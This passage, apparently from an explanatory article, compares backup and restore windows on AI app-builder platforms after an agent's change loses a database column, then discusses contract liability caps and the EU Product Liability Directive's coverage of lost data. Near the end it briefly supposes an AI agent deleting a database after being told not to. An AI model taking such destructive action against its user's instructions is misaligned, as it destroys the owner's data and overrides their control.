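On the Core plan, both kinds of protection stop at seven days, so no setting would have saved the column. The owner would need an exported copy. A Pro customer who had kept the default window and never turned on daily backups would need one too.

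Upgrading after the discovery wouldn't help either, because a longer window does not bring back history that has already expired. In this example, the owner could have extended the window as late as the afternoon of 8 March and still kept the history from the moment before publishing.

With a 28-day restore window, the numbers can still be recovered, but restoring the whole database to 2:59 p.m. on 1 March would erase the ten days of orders placed since then unless the owner exported them first.

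It would be safer to leave the live database as it is and open the read-only view of 1 March. The owner can ask the agent to add the column again, publish the change, then turn on editing for the production database and copy in the old numbers. Copying the numbers for 530 customers, at 15 seconds each, would take a little over two hours, but it needs no code and keeps the new orders. The historical view isn't available for every database, though, and it may not show data from before a change of the database's password.

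Lovable's default refusal would probably have prevented the same mistake. On Base44's Elite plan, the loss would be three days too old to restore from a backup. On its Business plan, the backup would still exist, but a restore does not bring back fields that are no longer in the table. The owner could instead download the old table as a spreadsheet and copy the numbers from it.

On Supabase, the Pro plan's seven days of backups would be too short, but the Team plan's 14 days would be enough. Some paid customers can restore a backup into a new project without changing the live one. Somebody could then copy the numbers into the live project without losing any orders. The second project costs extra while it runs.

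For structural changes, Lovable's default of keeping the old column seems better suited to non-programmers than a few more weeks of history, because it helps even if nobody notices a problem for a year. A longer retention window helps only if the owner notices the loss before the window ends. The window matters more for rows that an agent or an owner deletes.

### What the owner can claim from the platform

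Platform documentation often makes the owner responsible for preparing for recovery. As of December 2026, Replit tells users that they are responsible for keeping track of their releases and identifying "tested, healthy versions" to return to. It keeps the logs of each release for 30 days. A programmer may already have a routine for tracking releases. A shop owner could write down the date of each update and what they checked, but only if they knew they were responsible for doing so.

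Contracts for online software commonly provide the service "as is", exclude compensation for lost data or lost profits, and cap any remaining liability at a fixed sum or at the fees the customer paid over some period. These terms differ between companies, plans and countries, and courts do not enforce all of them.

A liability cap based on fees can be far below the cost of the loss. Suppose the shop owner pays $25 a month and the contract limits liability to 12 months' fees, or $300. Contacting 530 customers to ask for their phone numbers again, at five minutes each, would take about 44 hours. At $20 an hour, that is about $880 of work, not counting lost sales.

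Consumer law in many countries limits how far a company can exclude liability to private customers. Someone who buys a subscription for their shop usually counts as a business and often gets less of this protection, even if they work alone and have never hired a programmer.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, seems to offer more protection. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without requiring the injured person to prove negligence. Software counts as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet, and the destruction or corruption of data counts as damage. Manufacturers cannot exclude this liability by contract.

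But the directive covers lost data only if it was not used for professional purposes. The rule for physical property is less strict, excluding only property used exclusively for professional purposes. Someone who uses a laptop both at home and at work can therefore claim for damage to the laptop, but not for the loss of any data they also used for work.

The shop's customer list is therefore outside the directive, even if the owner also uses it to send birthday cards to friends. A teacher's app for managing school trips is probably outside it too. A family's recipe collection or a private diary could be covered. The membership list of a club run by volunteers is harder to classify, and courts may have to decide.

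Even a private user would have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the loss. The user would have a stronger case if the agent deleted a database after being told not to than if it asked for permission and received it. If the user could restore the data from a backup at no cost, there might be no financial loss to compensate, so providing a working restore feature also protects the platform.

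The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Claims would rely on national law, so an owner would need to check what their country has adopted. App builders already on sale by then may also be covered, because their makers update them constantly and the directive can treat a substantially modified product as a new one. It may take court cases to settle which updates are substantial enough.

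The directive could also make the app's owner liable. Someone who develops software and supplies it commercially can count as its manufacturer, and the definition does not require them to have written the code by hand. If a fitness trainer used an agent to build a paid app for clients' private training diaries, and a defect in the app destroyed the diaries, the clients might have a claim against the trainer. The trainer could not use the directive to claim compensation from the platform for the business's own lost records.
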